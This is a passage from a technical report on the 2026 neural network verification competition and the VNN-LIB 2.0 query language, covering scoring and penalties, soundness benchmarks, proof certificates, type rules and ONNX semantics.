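Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Using the same software for every check makes the verdicts repeatable, but ONNX Runtime's output is itself rounded. If the reference machine adds the three-number sum above from left to right, the input is an exact counterexample on that machine, and it would count against a tool that had correctly proved y ≤ 0.6 for that single point over the real numbers. The tool would lose 150 points even though its proof, which is about real arithmetic rather than the machine's, contains no error.

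### One benchmark with overlapping answers

The results of 2026 contain at least one pair of contradictory answers that the organisers accepted. It is in a benchmark on adaptive cruise control with 50 instances:

| Tool | Proved | Violations accepted | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 | 0 |
| n2v | 23 | 16 | 0 |
| NNV | 18 | 1 | 0 |

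α,β-CROWN answered all 50 instances and reported 16 violations. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17, so each of them found a violation on at least one instance that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. An exact counterexample would have cost α,β-CROWN 150 points. The likeliest explanation is therefore a counterexample that met the output constraints only within the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues list results for individual instances only in the regular track, and this benchmark belongs to the extended track, so their report doesn't identify the instance or confirm the cause.

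Even if the tolerance is the cause, α,β-CROWN isn't necessarily right. The property may hold despite the near miss, or it may fail at another input nearby.

None of the other 29 benchmarks has totals that overlap like this, but tools could still contradict each other on them. Two tools can disagree without pushing the totals over the limit if a benchmark has many unsolved instances.

### What the penalties include

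Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 penalised answers in the regular track. These include both false answers and correct "sat" answers whose counterexamples were missing or invalid, so a high number alone is not evidence that a tool's proofs are unsound.

Agate received 955 of the penalties, and the late bug in its counterexample files explains them well on most benchmarks. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, other tools confirmed 662 violations and Agate received 661 penalties. On ACAS Xu, the figures were 47 and 46. Agate apparently found nearly all of these violations but wrote the counterexamples to file incorrectly.

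On three benchmarks, however, Agate has more penalties than there are accepted violations:

| Benchmark | Agate's penalties | Most violations accepted from one tool |
|---|---|---|
| cGAN | 18 | 12 |
| ml4acopf | 15 | 6 |
| NN4Sys | 1 | 0 |

The organisers penalise an "unsat" answer only if another tool has a valid counterexample. The surplus of 16 must therefore be "sat" answers, most of which contradict proofs by α,β-CROWN. A bug in writing files doesn't easily explain these answers, so Shriver is probably right to call it only a contributing cause.

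Penalties also kept NeuralSAT out of third place. It solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances but received 86 penalties, which reduced its score on the benchmark to zero. Without them, it would have earned 89.2 points for those 963 answers, raising its total to 1,814.7, just above PyRAT's 1,813.6. The totals don't show whether the penalties were for false proofs or faulty counterexamples. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use NeuralSAT, because users can easily detect a faulty counterexample but not a false proof.

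### Benchmarks with known answers

Replay cannot confirm an "unsat" answer, which stands until a tool produces an exact counterexample. If all the tools miss the same violation, an incorrect "unsat" answer still receives full points.

The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to make such proofs easier to catch. It has 60 instances on two small networks, one of them residual, and uses only common operators, so few tools should have to skip it for lack of support. The team built counterexamples into some of the instances and made them hard to find with standard attacks. A tool may wrongly return "unsat" on these instances if it treats a failed attack as a sign of safety or computes incorrect bounds.

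| Tool | Proved | Violations accepted | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple, which uses a standard attack, found none of the 45 violations, so the designers hid them well. It wasn't penalised, because it answered "unknown" or ran out of time instead of claiming a proof. All eight of NeuralSAT's penalties were on instances where α,β-CROWN had an accepted counterexample. NeuralSAT either reported false proofs there or found violations but described them incorrectly.

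α,β-CROWN's own penalty is easier to interpret. It is on the one instance that no tool solved. With no valid counterexample from anyone, an "unsat" would have gone unpunished, so α,β-CROWN must have answered "sat" with an input that failed the check. This cost it first place on its own team's benchmark, although it solved six more instances than Vibecheck.

That instance also shows a gap in the scoring, because in 2026 the organisers still judged answers by what the competing tools had found, even though the designers know where they hid counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using the known answers as the reference instead.

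Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark takes its answers from logic instead. He generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas, each an "and" of clauses with three variables or negated variables per clause. A network with one hidden layer then evaluates the formula. One way to do this is to give each clause a Relu. For the clause "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the Relu is

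Relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = Relu(c − a − b).

It equals 1 if a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to break the clause, and 0 for every other combination. Subtracting all the clause values from 1 gives an output y₁ that reaches 1 only if no clause is broken. Two further Relus per variable compute how far it is from 0 or 1:

x − Relu(2x − 1), for x between 0 and 1.

This equals x when x is at most one half and 1 − x otherwise. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these values over all variables, and an input satisfies the query if y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

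In this construction, if the formula is unsatisfiable, any nearly binary input violates some clause almost completely and leaves y₁ close to 0 or below, so the tolerance of 10⁻⁴ can't change the answer to sat. If the formula is satisfiable, y₁ can reach 1 but never exceed it, and y₂ can reach 0 but never go lower. A tool that computes an upper bound of 0.9999999 for y₁ instead of 1 would wrongly conclude that the property holds, so satisfiable formulas are a good test of whether a tool rounds its bounds in the safe direction.

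Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright and α,β-CROWN solved all 100 instances. NNV and n2v found all 50 violations but completed no proofs. SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA one, all on satisfiable formulas. The penalties could be for false proofs of the kind just described, or for counterexamples whose values were not close enough to 0 and 1.

A perfect score here is evidence about only a narrow part of a tool. The networks have a single hidden layer and no convolutions or attention, so an error in the rule for Softmax would never show up. The competition's list also alternates strictly between satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances, so a tool could get every "unsat" right from position alone, though it would still need real counterexamples for the satisfiable half.

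### The 200 proofs on image transformers

Neither of these benchmarks can show whether ACT's 200 "unsat" answers on the image transformers are right. ACT took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds per instance, excluding start-up time. α,β-CROWN, the next tool, took more than a minute for some of its 123 proofs, under a 100-second limit.

α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs support ACT's answers on those instances. For the remaining 77 there is much less to go on. Before choosing the instances, the designers attacked each image from 1,000 starting points with 100 steps each and dropped those for which they found a violation. The properties that survived are probably true in most cases, and a tool with tighter bounds could prove more of them than its rivals. But SoundnessBench shows that a network can have violations that such attacks miss, even if its designers had to put them there on purpose.

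ACT's ten penalties on other benchmarks don't settle the matter either. Three are on ACAS Xu instances that several other tools proved, so ACT must have claimed violations that it couldn't demonstrate. The other seven are on a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, where other tools' counterexamples were accepted. On these seven, ACT may have reported false proofs, which would be a bad sign for its proofs for transformers, or written invalid counterexamples, which would have little bearing on them.

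ACT has a built-in test for unsound bounds. It runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the values inside the network stay within the bounds ACT has computed. If a neuron's bounds are 0 and 1 and a sample gives 1.2, the bounding rule must be wrong. Because the test relies on samples, it catches gross errors but can miss an error that affects only a small part of the region.

### Proof certificates

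A tool could also support an "unsat" with a certificate, as TorchLean requires. For the two-input network with the box from 0 to 0.74998, the certificate needs only two cases. If x₀ + x₁ ≤ 1, then y₁ is 0, and a violation would require

1 ≤ y₀ ≤ y₁ = 0.

If x₀ + x₁ ≥ 1, then y₁ = 2x₀ + 2x₁ − 2, and a violation would require

1 ≤ y₀ ≤ y₁ = 2x₀ + 2x₁ − 2 ≤ 0.99992.

Both are impossible. The certificate lists the cases and, for each one, the inequalities to add and the factor to multiply each by (here 2 for each upper bound on the inputs). The checking program confirms that the cases cover the whole region and that each sum is a contradiction. It doesn't depend on how the verifier found the proof, so it can be short enough for people to inspect.

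For a large network, the verifier may split the problem into a huge number of pieces, and the certificate needs a contradiction for each. Tools would have to store all these contradictions, and the organisers would have to check them. Ladner and colleagues cite research on producing such proofs from as early as 2022, including later work by the NeuralSAT team, but the competition doesn't require proofs yet.

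A checker that calculates with exact fractions avoids rounding errors, but it confirms the statement only for the network computed with real numbers. In the example, y₁ stays 0.00008 below the limit. That margin is hundreds of times the rounding error of such a small network in 32-bit arithmetic, so the proof also holds in practice when the network runs on a machine, though it might not if the margin were 10⁻⁹.

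The checker also needs an exact definition of the statement the certificate is supposed to prove, so Roy and colleagues consider VNN-LIB 1.0's lack of formal semantics an obstacle to certificates.

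## VNN-LIB 2.0, December 2025 to May 2026

VNN-LIB 2.0 gives verification queries the exact definition that version 1.0 lacked. It began as a student project at the University of Western Australia. Two master's students, Ann Roy and Allen Antony, wrote a rough draft with help from the Italian group behind the first version, and Daggitt (2025) circulated it on 31 July 2025 in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*. The draft contained a grammar, but the formal semantics was unfinished. Daggitt hoped VNN-COMP would adopt the language in 2026. Version 2.0 was released on 14 December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published the theory behind it in May 2026.

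### The two-input example, rewritten

The network from the earlier sections computes y₀ = 1 + Relu(x₀ − x₁) and y₁ = 2·Relu(x₀ + x₁ − 1), and the query looks for a point in the unit square with y₀ ≤ y₁. In version 2.0 the file reads:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
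(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

The first line gives the version of the language, so a program that can't read the file can report why. The network declaration introduces a network `f` with one input tensor and one output tensor, each a table of 32-bit floating-point numbers with one row and two columns. The assertions constrain individual elements of these tensors. All declarations must come before the first assertion.

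Positions count from zero, so `X[0,1]` is the element in row 0 and column 1. Every dimension needs an index, so `X[1]` is an error here. For a colour image, `X[0,2,5,7]` is the value for colour 2, row 5 and column 7. Users don't have to convert that position into a single number, the step that Demarchi and colleagues got wrong in their description of version 1.0.

The new files are somewhat shorter than the old ones. For a query about a 28 × 28 greyscale image, one three-line network declaration replaces the 794 declarations needed before. The 1,568 lines of pixel bounds remain because an assertion still compares single numbers and can't bound a whole tensor.

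Assertions can combine inputs and outputs in one formula. The LinearizeNN benchmark had to add a layer to its network in order to compare the output with a linear function of the input. For the function 2x + 1 and a margin of 0.1, the comparison now fits in the query:

```
(assert (or
  (<= (- Y[0,0] (* 2.0 X[0,0]) 1.0) -0.1)
  (>= (- Y[0,0] (* 2.0 X[0,0]) 1.0) 0.1)))
```

The grammar also lets a formula multiply two variables, so an author can force an input to be 0 or 1 by requiring it to equal its own square. This avoids the doubling of cases that an `or` causes. The grammar still has no sine, so the power-grid benchmark would have to keep its trigonometry in the ONNX file. It also has no "not" or "for every", and the author still has to negate the property by hand.

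In VNN-LIB 2.0, every `and` and `or` needs at least two members, so the grammar no longer allows one-member groups such as `(and (>= Y_0 Y_3))`, which are common in older robustness files.

The declaration does not name an ONNX file, so the user connects `f` to one when calling the verifier. The names `f`, `X` and `Y` need not match anything inside that file. Roy and colleagues argue that a query should constrain the function a network computes, regardless of the names in its file. A benchmark's queries therefore still work after someone re-exports the network with a different tool.

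### More inputs, more outputs and hidden values

A network declaration can list any number of inputs and outputs, each with its own type. Suppose a braking network takes a camera image and the car's speed, and returns a braking force and the number of the object class it has recognised:

```
(declare-network brake
  (declare-input  image float32 [1,3,64,64])
  (declare-input  speed float32 [1,1])
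  (declare-output force float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output class int64   [1,1]))

(assert (>= speed[0,0] 20.0))
(assert (== class[0,0] 4))
(assert (<= force[0,0] 0.1))
```

If class 4 stands for pedestrians, this asks whether the network can recognise a pedestrian at high speed and hardly brake. (A real query would also bound the pixels.)

The verifier matches these declarations to the ONNX file by order, not by name. If the file lists the speed first, the shapes don't match and the type check fails. But the check can miss a wrong order when two inputs have the same shape. If a network takes left and right camera images of the same size and the query lists them in the wrong order, every check passes and the verifier's result applies to a car with its cameras swapped.

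A query can also refer to values inside the network. In the ONNX file of the two-input example, the tensor `r` holds the results of the two Relus, and a `declare-hidden` line makes it available:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-hidden Z float32 [1,2] "r")
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))
```

The added assertion `(>= Z[0,1] 0.4)` restricts the search to inputs for which the second Relu returns at least 0.4. That Relu computes x₀ − x₁, so x₁ can be at most 0.6. As a result, y₁ is at most 1.2 while y₀ is at least 1.4, and the answer changes from sat to unsat. With 0.3 instead of 0.4, the answer would still be sat. Roy and colleagues envision larger uses, such as properties of attention mechanisms or of the internal code that an encoder passes to a decoder.

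Here the query does depend on a name in the ONNX file. It refers to a value rather than a node because one node may produce several outputs and ONNX treats node names as optional diagnostic labels. Value names must be unique within a graph, so `"r"` can refer to only one tensor. Roy and colleagues expect these names to follow C identifier rules, which ONNX recommends but does not require. Re-exporting the model may also rename or remove the tensor, and the query would then no longer match the model.

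### Several networks in one query

A query may declare more than one network. Take an encoder that compresses three numbers into one and a decoder that restores them:

```
(declare-network encoder
  (declare-input  A float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network decoder
  (declare-input  C float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,3]))

(assert (== B[0,0] C[0,0]))
```

The assertion connects the two. Formally, C is an input like A, so a counterexample must give a value for it, and that value must equal the encoder's output in every digit. If the encoder's output differs in the last digit on another machine, the counterexample fails there even when the decoder's result clearly violates the property. Such connections also need one equation per number, so passing an image of 3 × 64 × 64 values from one network to the next would take 12,288 equations.

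Two declarations can describe how networks are related. The first, `isomorphic-to`, states that two networks have the same graph but may have different weights, as before and after retraining. The following query asks whether retraining has changed the output by more than 0.1 for any input (again without the bounds on the inputs):

```
(declare-network old
  (declare-input  A float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))

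(declare-network new
  (isomorphic-to old)
  (declare-input  C float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))

(assert (== A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (or
  (> (- B[0,0] D[0,0]) 0.1)
  (> (- D[0,0] B[0,0]) 0.1)))
```

A bound on the old network may not hold for the new one, but a verifier can pair up their neurons and bound the difference within each pair. Suppose the old network computes 2x and the new one 2.1x, for x from 0 to 1. Bounding the outputs separately gives ranges of 0 to 2 and 0 to 2.1, which allow a difference of up to 2.1. Subtracting first gives 0.1x, which is at most 0.1, so a query for a larger difference is unsat.

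The second declaration, `equal-to`, is stricter. Both names must stand for the same model file. Two files that compute the same function don't qualify.

### Monotonicity without a merged network

To test monotonicity, the NN4Sys designers had to merge two copies of the network and put a fixed threshold between the inputs. With `equal-to`, the query for the small network f(x) = Relu(x) − Relu(x − 1) needs neither:

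```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  C float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))

(assert (>= A[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= C[0,0] 2.0))
(assert (<= A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (> B[0,0] D[0,0]))
```

The third assertion requires the first input to be no larger than the second, and the fourth requires the first output to be larger than the second. The answer is unsat because f never decreases between inputs 0 and 2. The query covers every pair of points in that range, including pairs on the same side of the old threshold.

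This answers Roy and colleagues' objections to merged files, because the verifier works on the deployed file and has the information from the start that `f` and `g` are copies. It can also prove the property without comparing two runs, by showing that the slope of `f` is never negative.

The query is still hard for a tool that only handles boxes of inputs, because `(<= A[0,0] C[0,0])` does not define a box. Such a tool may have to build the merged network internally. Roy and colleagues expect sharing bounds to improve efficiency "drastically", but they report no timings.

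Neither relation may refer to a network that itself refers to another. A third copy `h` must be declared `(equal-to f)`, not `(equal-to g)`, because `g` already refers to `f`. This doesn't limit what can be expressed, since a copy of a copy is also a copy of the original, and it means verifiers don't have to look for circular references.

### Why a query has no meaning on its own

An SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, so two solver developers who disagree about what it means can look up the answer in the standard. A VNN-LIB query also depends on an ONNX file, and ONNX files have no formally defined meaning.

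ONNX publishes a specification that it calls normative, but the specification is written in prose. Cordeiro and colleagues quote the documentation of the convolution operator, which in 2024 described the computation in one sentence and gave no formula. For other details, such as how Add handles tensors of different shapes, the documentation referred readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), which covers aircraft software, also finds that operator definitions sometimes lack critical details. ONNX defines some operators more exactly by expanding them into a graph of simpler ones, but the simpler ones still need definitions.

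An ONNX model is supposed to give the same output whenever it receives the same input. But ONNX does not fix the order of additions inside an operator, and because of rounding, the last digits of the result depend on that order. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a report that ONNX Runtime can choose between several convolution algorithms on a graphics card, and that the choice varies between runs.

ONNX also keeps changing, so a query standard that described one version in full would go out of date with each new opset.

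### Network theories

Roy and colleagues solve this by writing the standard around a gap of a precise shape. They list what a model format must supply before queries about its models have a meaning, and call any complete set of answers a network theory. The definitions of VNN-LIB refer only to that list:

| What a network theory must supply | Example from ONNX |
|---|---|
| number types | float32, int64 |
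| which written numbers belong to each type | 0.5 is a float32 but not an int32 |
| what counts as a tensor and as a model | the objects stored in `.onnx` files |
| names for values inside a model, and a list of its outputs | `r`; `y` |
| the types and shapes a model accepts and returns | float32 [1,2] for both |
| when two models are isomorphic | same graph, other weights |
| the function a model computes for each named value | y₀ and y₁ as functions of x₀ and x₁ |
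| comparison and arithmetic for each number type | how `<=` treats two float32 numbers |

In practice each opset gives one theory. The query file doesn't mention the opset, because the verifier reads it from the ONNX file. For the same six equal scores, the Softmax returns 1/6 under opset 12 and 1/3 under opset 13, so a query for an output of at least 0.25 is correctly unsat with the older file and correctly sat with the newer one. Roy and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports a verification result should state the ONNX version as well as the VNN-LIB version, which people sometimes omit.

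If a query involves several files with different opsets, the verifier should currently report an error. Someone comparing an old network with a retrained version may therefore have to re-export one of them first. The standard's developers are discussing how to relax this rule for compatible opsets.

Nothing in the list is specific to ONNX. A theory for PyTorch's own model files would give the same queries a meaning there.

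With a theory in place, the meaning of a query is short. Let N be the network declarations, M the model files that the user has assigned to them, and A the assertions. The query is satisfiable if

there is an input assignment X such that every assertion in A is true in Δ(N, M, X).

An input assignment gives a tensor for every declared input. The theory supplies the function that the file computes, which determines the values of the other declared variables. Δ is the table of all declared variables and their values. In the two-input example, if the assignment sets X to (1, 1), the function gives (1, 2) for Y. Δ then has two entries, and the assertions become 1 ≥ 0, 1 ≤ 1, 1 ≥ 0, 1 ≤ 1 and 1 ≤ 2. All five are true, so the query is sat. In the monotonicity query, Δ would have four entries, two from each copy of the network.

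This definition needs no special rules for hidden values or several networks, since they only add entries to the table. It also settles the old confusion about whether a file describes safe or unsafe behaviour, by defining the file as a description of what the verifier should look for.

### Type rules

A query has a meaning only if it passes a type check. Both sides of a comparison must have the same number type, and so must all the terms of a sum. The language never converts one type to another, even where this would be harmless, as in adding a 16-bit number to a 32-bit one. The check also rejects an index outside a tensor's declared shape.

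A written number takes its type from the variables around it, provided the theory accepts it there. In the braking example, `(== class[0,0] 4)` is fine, but a theory would be expected to reject 4.5 in the same place. A comparison without variables, such as `(<= 0.0 1.0)`, has no type and is therefore an error.

The rules catch real mistakes, but they also restrict a use that Roy and colleagues mention, comparing a network with its quantised version, which stores numbers as small integers. The rule for `isomorphic-to` allows the two networks to have different number types. But if one returns float32 and the other int8, no assertion can compare their outputs, because the types differ. The comparison works only if both network files take and return the same type, or if the specification doesn't use exact types at all.

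Theories must also define details that version 1.0 left unspecified. For example, the upper bound 0.6798577687 in ACAS Xu property 1 has no exact 32-bit form, so a theory must specify whether to reject it or round it, and in which direction to round.

Comparisons need the same care because standard floating-point arithmetic includes a special value, "not a number", which results from operations such as subtracting infinity from infinity. Every `<`, `<=`, `>` or `>=` comparison with it is false. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1, and the query encodes a violation as y > 1. If the network returns "not a number" for some input, the property fails there, but that input doesn't satisfy the query. A query writer can cover this case by adding the alternative `(!= Y[0,0] Y[0,0])`, which is true only when the output is "not a number".

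### Permission to use real numbers

Under a strict reading, the many verifiers that ignore rounding could not guarantee a correct answer to a `float32` query. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore has an additional type, `real`. The author of the two-input query would write:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))
```

A query that uses the `real` type must use it for every variable. The type lets the verifier ignore rounding, and by using it, the query's author acknowledges that the answer may not hold for the network as deployed. Formally, Roy and colleagues construct a second network theory from the first. The second theory has a single number type, accepts the same files as long as the shapes match, and replaces each file's function with a version over the real numbers. The rest of the definition is unchanged.

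This permission is partly practical, since a standard that ruled out most existing tools would probably have found few users. Roy and colleagues also see `real` as a step towards sound floating-point verification. The permission makes the files clearer too. Version 1.0 had only the type `Real`, so readers couldn't tell whether an author had considered rounding. Readers can now see which question a real-valued tool is answering, and that question is defined well enough for the answer to be right or wrong.

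For now, `real` queries are also easier to define than `float32` ones, an argument that Roy and colleagues don't make. In the earlier example of adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a query for an output above 0.6 is unsat over the real numbers, but in 64-bit arithmetic the answer depends on the order of the additions. A network theory must supply one function, with one output for each input, so whoever writes it has to pick an order. A machine that adds in another order then computes a different function from the one in the theory.

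One argument against `real` is that users want to know how the network behaves on a machine, and, as Jia and Rinard showed, a proof over the real numbers doesn't guarantee that. A benchmark author has a good reason to choose `real`, since more tools can then take part, but an engineer who later relies on the proof may read "unsat" in a results table without ever seeing the property file. And if nearly all benchmarks use `real`, developers gain little in competition from modelling rounding properly.

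Ladner and colleagues check counterexamples with ONNX Runtime, which rounds numbers, so the check on a `real` query tests a slightly different query from the one in the file.

On balance, the permission improves on version 1.0, where every author granted it without knowing, but it doesn't make any result safer. Someone who needs a proof for the deployed network but has only a real-valued verifier can ask it to prove a slightly stronger property, with a margin larger than the network's possible rounding error.

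### What the Agda version proves

Roy and colleagues have also written the standard in Agda, a programming language and proof checker. Agda rejects definitions that leave out a case, so if someone added a new kind of assertion to the grammar without defining its meaning, the result would fail the check. The frozen copy for their paper, *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026), dates from 28 April 2026 and comes as a 792-megabyte container with everything needed to run it.

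Inconsistencies in the printed version show why this is useful. Its rule for `isomorphic-to` ends with `equal-to`, apparently copied from the rule before. Its grammar allows only letters, digits and underscores in names, but one example calls a network `f-copy`. A human reader can work out what was meant, but two developers writing parsers from the text might interpret it differently.

Later proofs can also refer to the Agda version. For example, a researcher could prove that expanding a formula into disjunctive normal form never changes a query's answer, or that a certificate checker accepts only valid certificates.

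These proofs concern the definition of the language, not whether any verifier follows it. A tool can read a query correctly and still have a faulty bounding rule for Softmax. The proofs also don't cover ONNX Runtime, because the Agda version takes the network theory as given. It shows that every well-typed query has one definite meaning if someone supplies the missing functions. Nobody can check whether ONNX Runtime computes those functions until they have been written down.

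### The safety profile for ONNX

A working group in the ONNX community, the ONNX Safety-Related Profile group (SONNX), has started on that. It formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX precisely enough for safety-critical systems. Its members include Airbus, Thales and the French research institutes ONERA and CEA, according to *Dependable AI*, an announcement by Critical Software, a Portuguese company that also takes part. In *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, Jenn presents the aim as meeting industrial and safety requirements without departing from the ONNX standard. Roy and colleagues note that the group had not announced a release date as of May 2026.

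Some of the work is public. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* presents a repository of definitions for a small set of operators, including Add and Sigmoid, written for the proof tool Why3. Each operator has an abstract formal definition that states the mathematics and a concrete one, a step-by-step program whose results provably agree with the abstract definition. The researchers generate C code from the concrete definition. A second paper extends the approach from single operators to whole ONNX graphs.

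Critical Software suggests using the generated code as a trusted reference for testing faster implementations. This would help when ONNX Runtime and a verifier disagree and nobody can say which is right. The definitions could also become the core of a network theory, though someone would have to translate them from Why3 to Agda or prove that the Why3 and Agda definitions match. If a profile covers only some operators, networks that use other operators would not benefit.

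### Parsers, logics and the command line

The most immediate benefit for developers of verifiers is that they no longer need to write a parser. Daggitt's team published one in C++ that also checks types, with versions for Python and Julia. Ladner and colleagues also list a version for OCaml. Daggitt's team generated the parser from the grammar, which should keep the two consistent.

The Python package on PyPI can also simplify arithmetic, expand a formula into disjunctive normal form and convert a query to the format that competition tools used before, so a developer can connect the new parser to an old verifier without rewriting the search. Queries that the old format could not express, such as those with two networks, will need more work. In the release notice, Daggitt describes the upgrade as three steps: adding the library, changing the code that traverses the property, and supporting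 the new command line. Daggitt also planned to send a team of students to help.

The standard allows for tools that handle only part of the language. It defines named logics, each covering a fragment of the language, as `QF_LRA` does in SMT-LIB. A verifier can also declare that it accepts only queries about a single network, and a program that generates queries can check this before sending one. Developers can therefore adopt version 2.0 without supporting hidden values or products of variables from the start.

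Tools report these limits through the standard command line. A conforming verifier has a `supports` command that lists its capabilities, and the VNN-LIB Solver Database collects the answers. Its scripts install each registered verifier once, run the command, store the output and delete the verifier again. Users can then search the stored records:

```
vnnfilter --arithmetic POLY --operators Conv
```

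This search finds verifiers that report support for polynomial arithmetic and convolutions. Searches like this could spare people much of the trial and error that comparisons used to involve. However, the database stores what each tool's developers programmed it to report, and the teams' own lists of supported benchmarks for VNN-COMP 2026 contained errors. A tool that reports support for Conv may still fail on a particular network because of an unusual attribute, the network's size or a bug.

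## The first competition with VNN-LIB 2.0, 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 was the first competition to use VNN-LIB 2.0, but teams could take part without adopting it. All 24 regular-track benchmarks and two of the six extended-track benchmarks came in both versions of the language. The other four extended-track benchmarks came only in version 2.0. They contain 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances (about 6%) and provide most of the evidence about which tools can use the new features.

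### From release to competition

Developers had seven months between the language's release in December 2025 and tool submission in mid-July 2026. On 21 January, the organisers held a half-day lab at AAAI, a large AI conference, in Singapore. VNN-COMP's programme lists a half-hour talk by Daggitt and Edoardo Manino on both versions of VNN-LIB, ONNX and the benchmarks, and a short session for tool developers that included parser libraries.

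A month later, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) did not mention version 2.0 and told teams to expect much the same procedures as in previous years. It set 8 May as the deadline for new benchmarks, so a developer who waited to see a 2.0-only benchmark before writing code for it may have had about two months. In 2021, by contrast, the rules allowed only VNN-LIB 1.0, so every team had to read it.

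### Two files for one property

According to Ladner and colleagues, tools could handle most of the 2.0 benchmarks and fell back on the 1.0 file when they met a construct they didn't support. The 1.0 files also let older tools compete. SobolBox, for example, reads only version 1.0 and has results on 11 benchmarks.

The fallback also limited what the regular track could test, since a property that has a 1.0 version can't require anything that 1.0 lacks. The LinearizeNN benchmark, for example, still has the extra layer that version 1.0 required. Its designers could drop the layer in a 2.0 file, but tools without 2.0 support would then have no version they could run.

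A team could also keep its verification method and use the official Python parser on PyPI to convert the 2.0 files to the older form. Every property with a 1.0 version should fit that form. "Supports VNN-LIB 2.0" can therefore mean anything from a new parser added to an old verifier to new methods for reasoning about several networks.

Having two files also creates a small risk for comparisons, because they may not define the same problem. If the 2.0 file uses `float32` where the 1.0 file can only use `Real`, two tools that read different files solve slightly different problems. This matters only when an output comes very close to its limit. But Ladner and colleagues don't say which version the organisers used to check counterexamples, so a reader can't rule out this effect for a disputed instance.

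### The four benchmarks that needed version 2.0

Ladner and colleagues had not received descriptions of the four 2.0-only benchmarks when they published their report, and their overview of network types and sizes omits all four. The names and the features of the language still indicate what each one probably tests:

| Benchmark | Networks | Likely new feature | Obstacle in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
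| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | nonlinear arithmetic | linear constraints only |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | two networks with the same graph | one network per query |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 31 | two copies of one network | one set of inputs and outputs |
| Smart Turn | 1 | several input tensors | one input tensor |

Each benchmark has 50 instances and a total time limit of 1.4 hours, or about 100 seconds per instance.

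In the cruise control benchmark, the full name includes "non linear". A braking rule is a natural example of a nonlinear property. A car that travels at v metres per second and slows down by 5 metres per second every second needs v²/10 metres to stop. Suppose that the controller must never accelerate when the gap d to the car ahead is shorter than that. A query for a violation would then include

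d ≤ v²/10 and acceleration > 0.

For speeds from 10 to 20 metres per second, the permitted region has a curved edge, with the maximum gap rising from 10 metres to 40 metres. The smallest box around this region also contains points that the rule doesn't cover, such as a speed of 10 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres. A proof for the whole box is valid for the region, but a violation found in the box may lie outside the region. Splitting the speed range at 15 reduces the excess area, because the largest gap in the slower half is then 22.5 metres.

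The isomorphic benchmark presumably compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks that have the same structure but different weights. ACAS Xu has only 45 networks, so the count of 50 must include either altered networks or pairs that the organisers counted as one. The monotonic benchmark presumably tests whether an output can move in the wrong direction when an input rises. Smart Turn's full name includes "multimodal", which suggests that its network takes more than one kind of input, such as sound and images.

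### Results

Six of the thirteen tools solved at least one of the 200 instances:

| Tool | Cruise control | Isomorphic | Monotonic | Smart Turn | Total solved | Of these, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 80 |
| Vibecheck | 49 | 38 | 50 | 50 | 187 | 66 |
| PyRAT | 49 | 40 | 50 | – | 139 | 72 |
| CORA | – | 32 | 47 | – | 79 | 28 |
| NNV | 19 | – | 50 | – | 69 | 18 |
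| n2v | 39 | – | – | – | 39 | 23 |

A dash means the tool doesn't appear in the results for that benchmark. The other seven tools have no results on any of the four benchmarks. α,β-CROWN answered every instance, but one of its cruise control proofs conflicts with a violation that the organisers accepted from two other tools.

Every solved instance of the monotonic and Smart Turn benchmarks was a violation. Violations of monotonicity can be easy to find because one small dip anywhere is enough. Take a network with one input between 0 and 1, whose output rises steadily from 0 to 1 except for a dip. Between the inputs 0.5 and 0.6, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.48. About 1.4% of all pairs x ≤ x′ then violate monotonicity, so a search that tries 500 random pairs finds a violation with probability

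1 − 0.986⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999.

ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so the numbers will differ for them, but NNV's results also suggest that the monotonicity violations were easy to find. NNV starts with a fixed number of simulations. It found all 50 monotonicity violations but only one violation in the cruise control benchmark, where other tools found 16 or 17.

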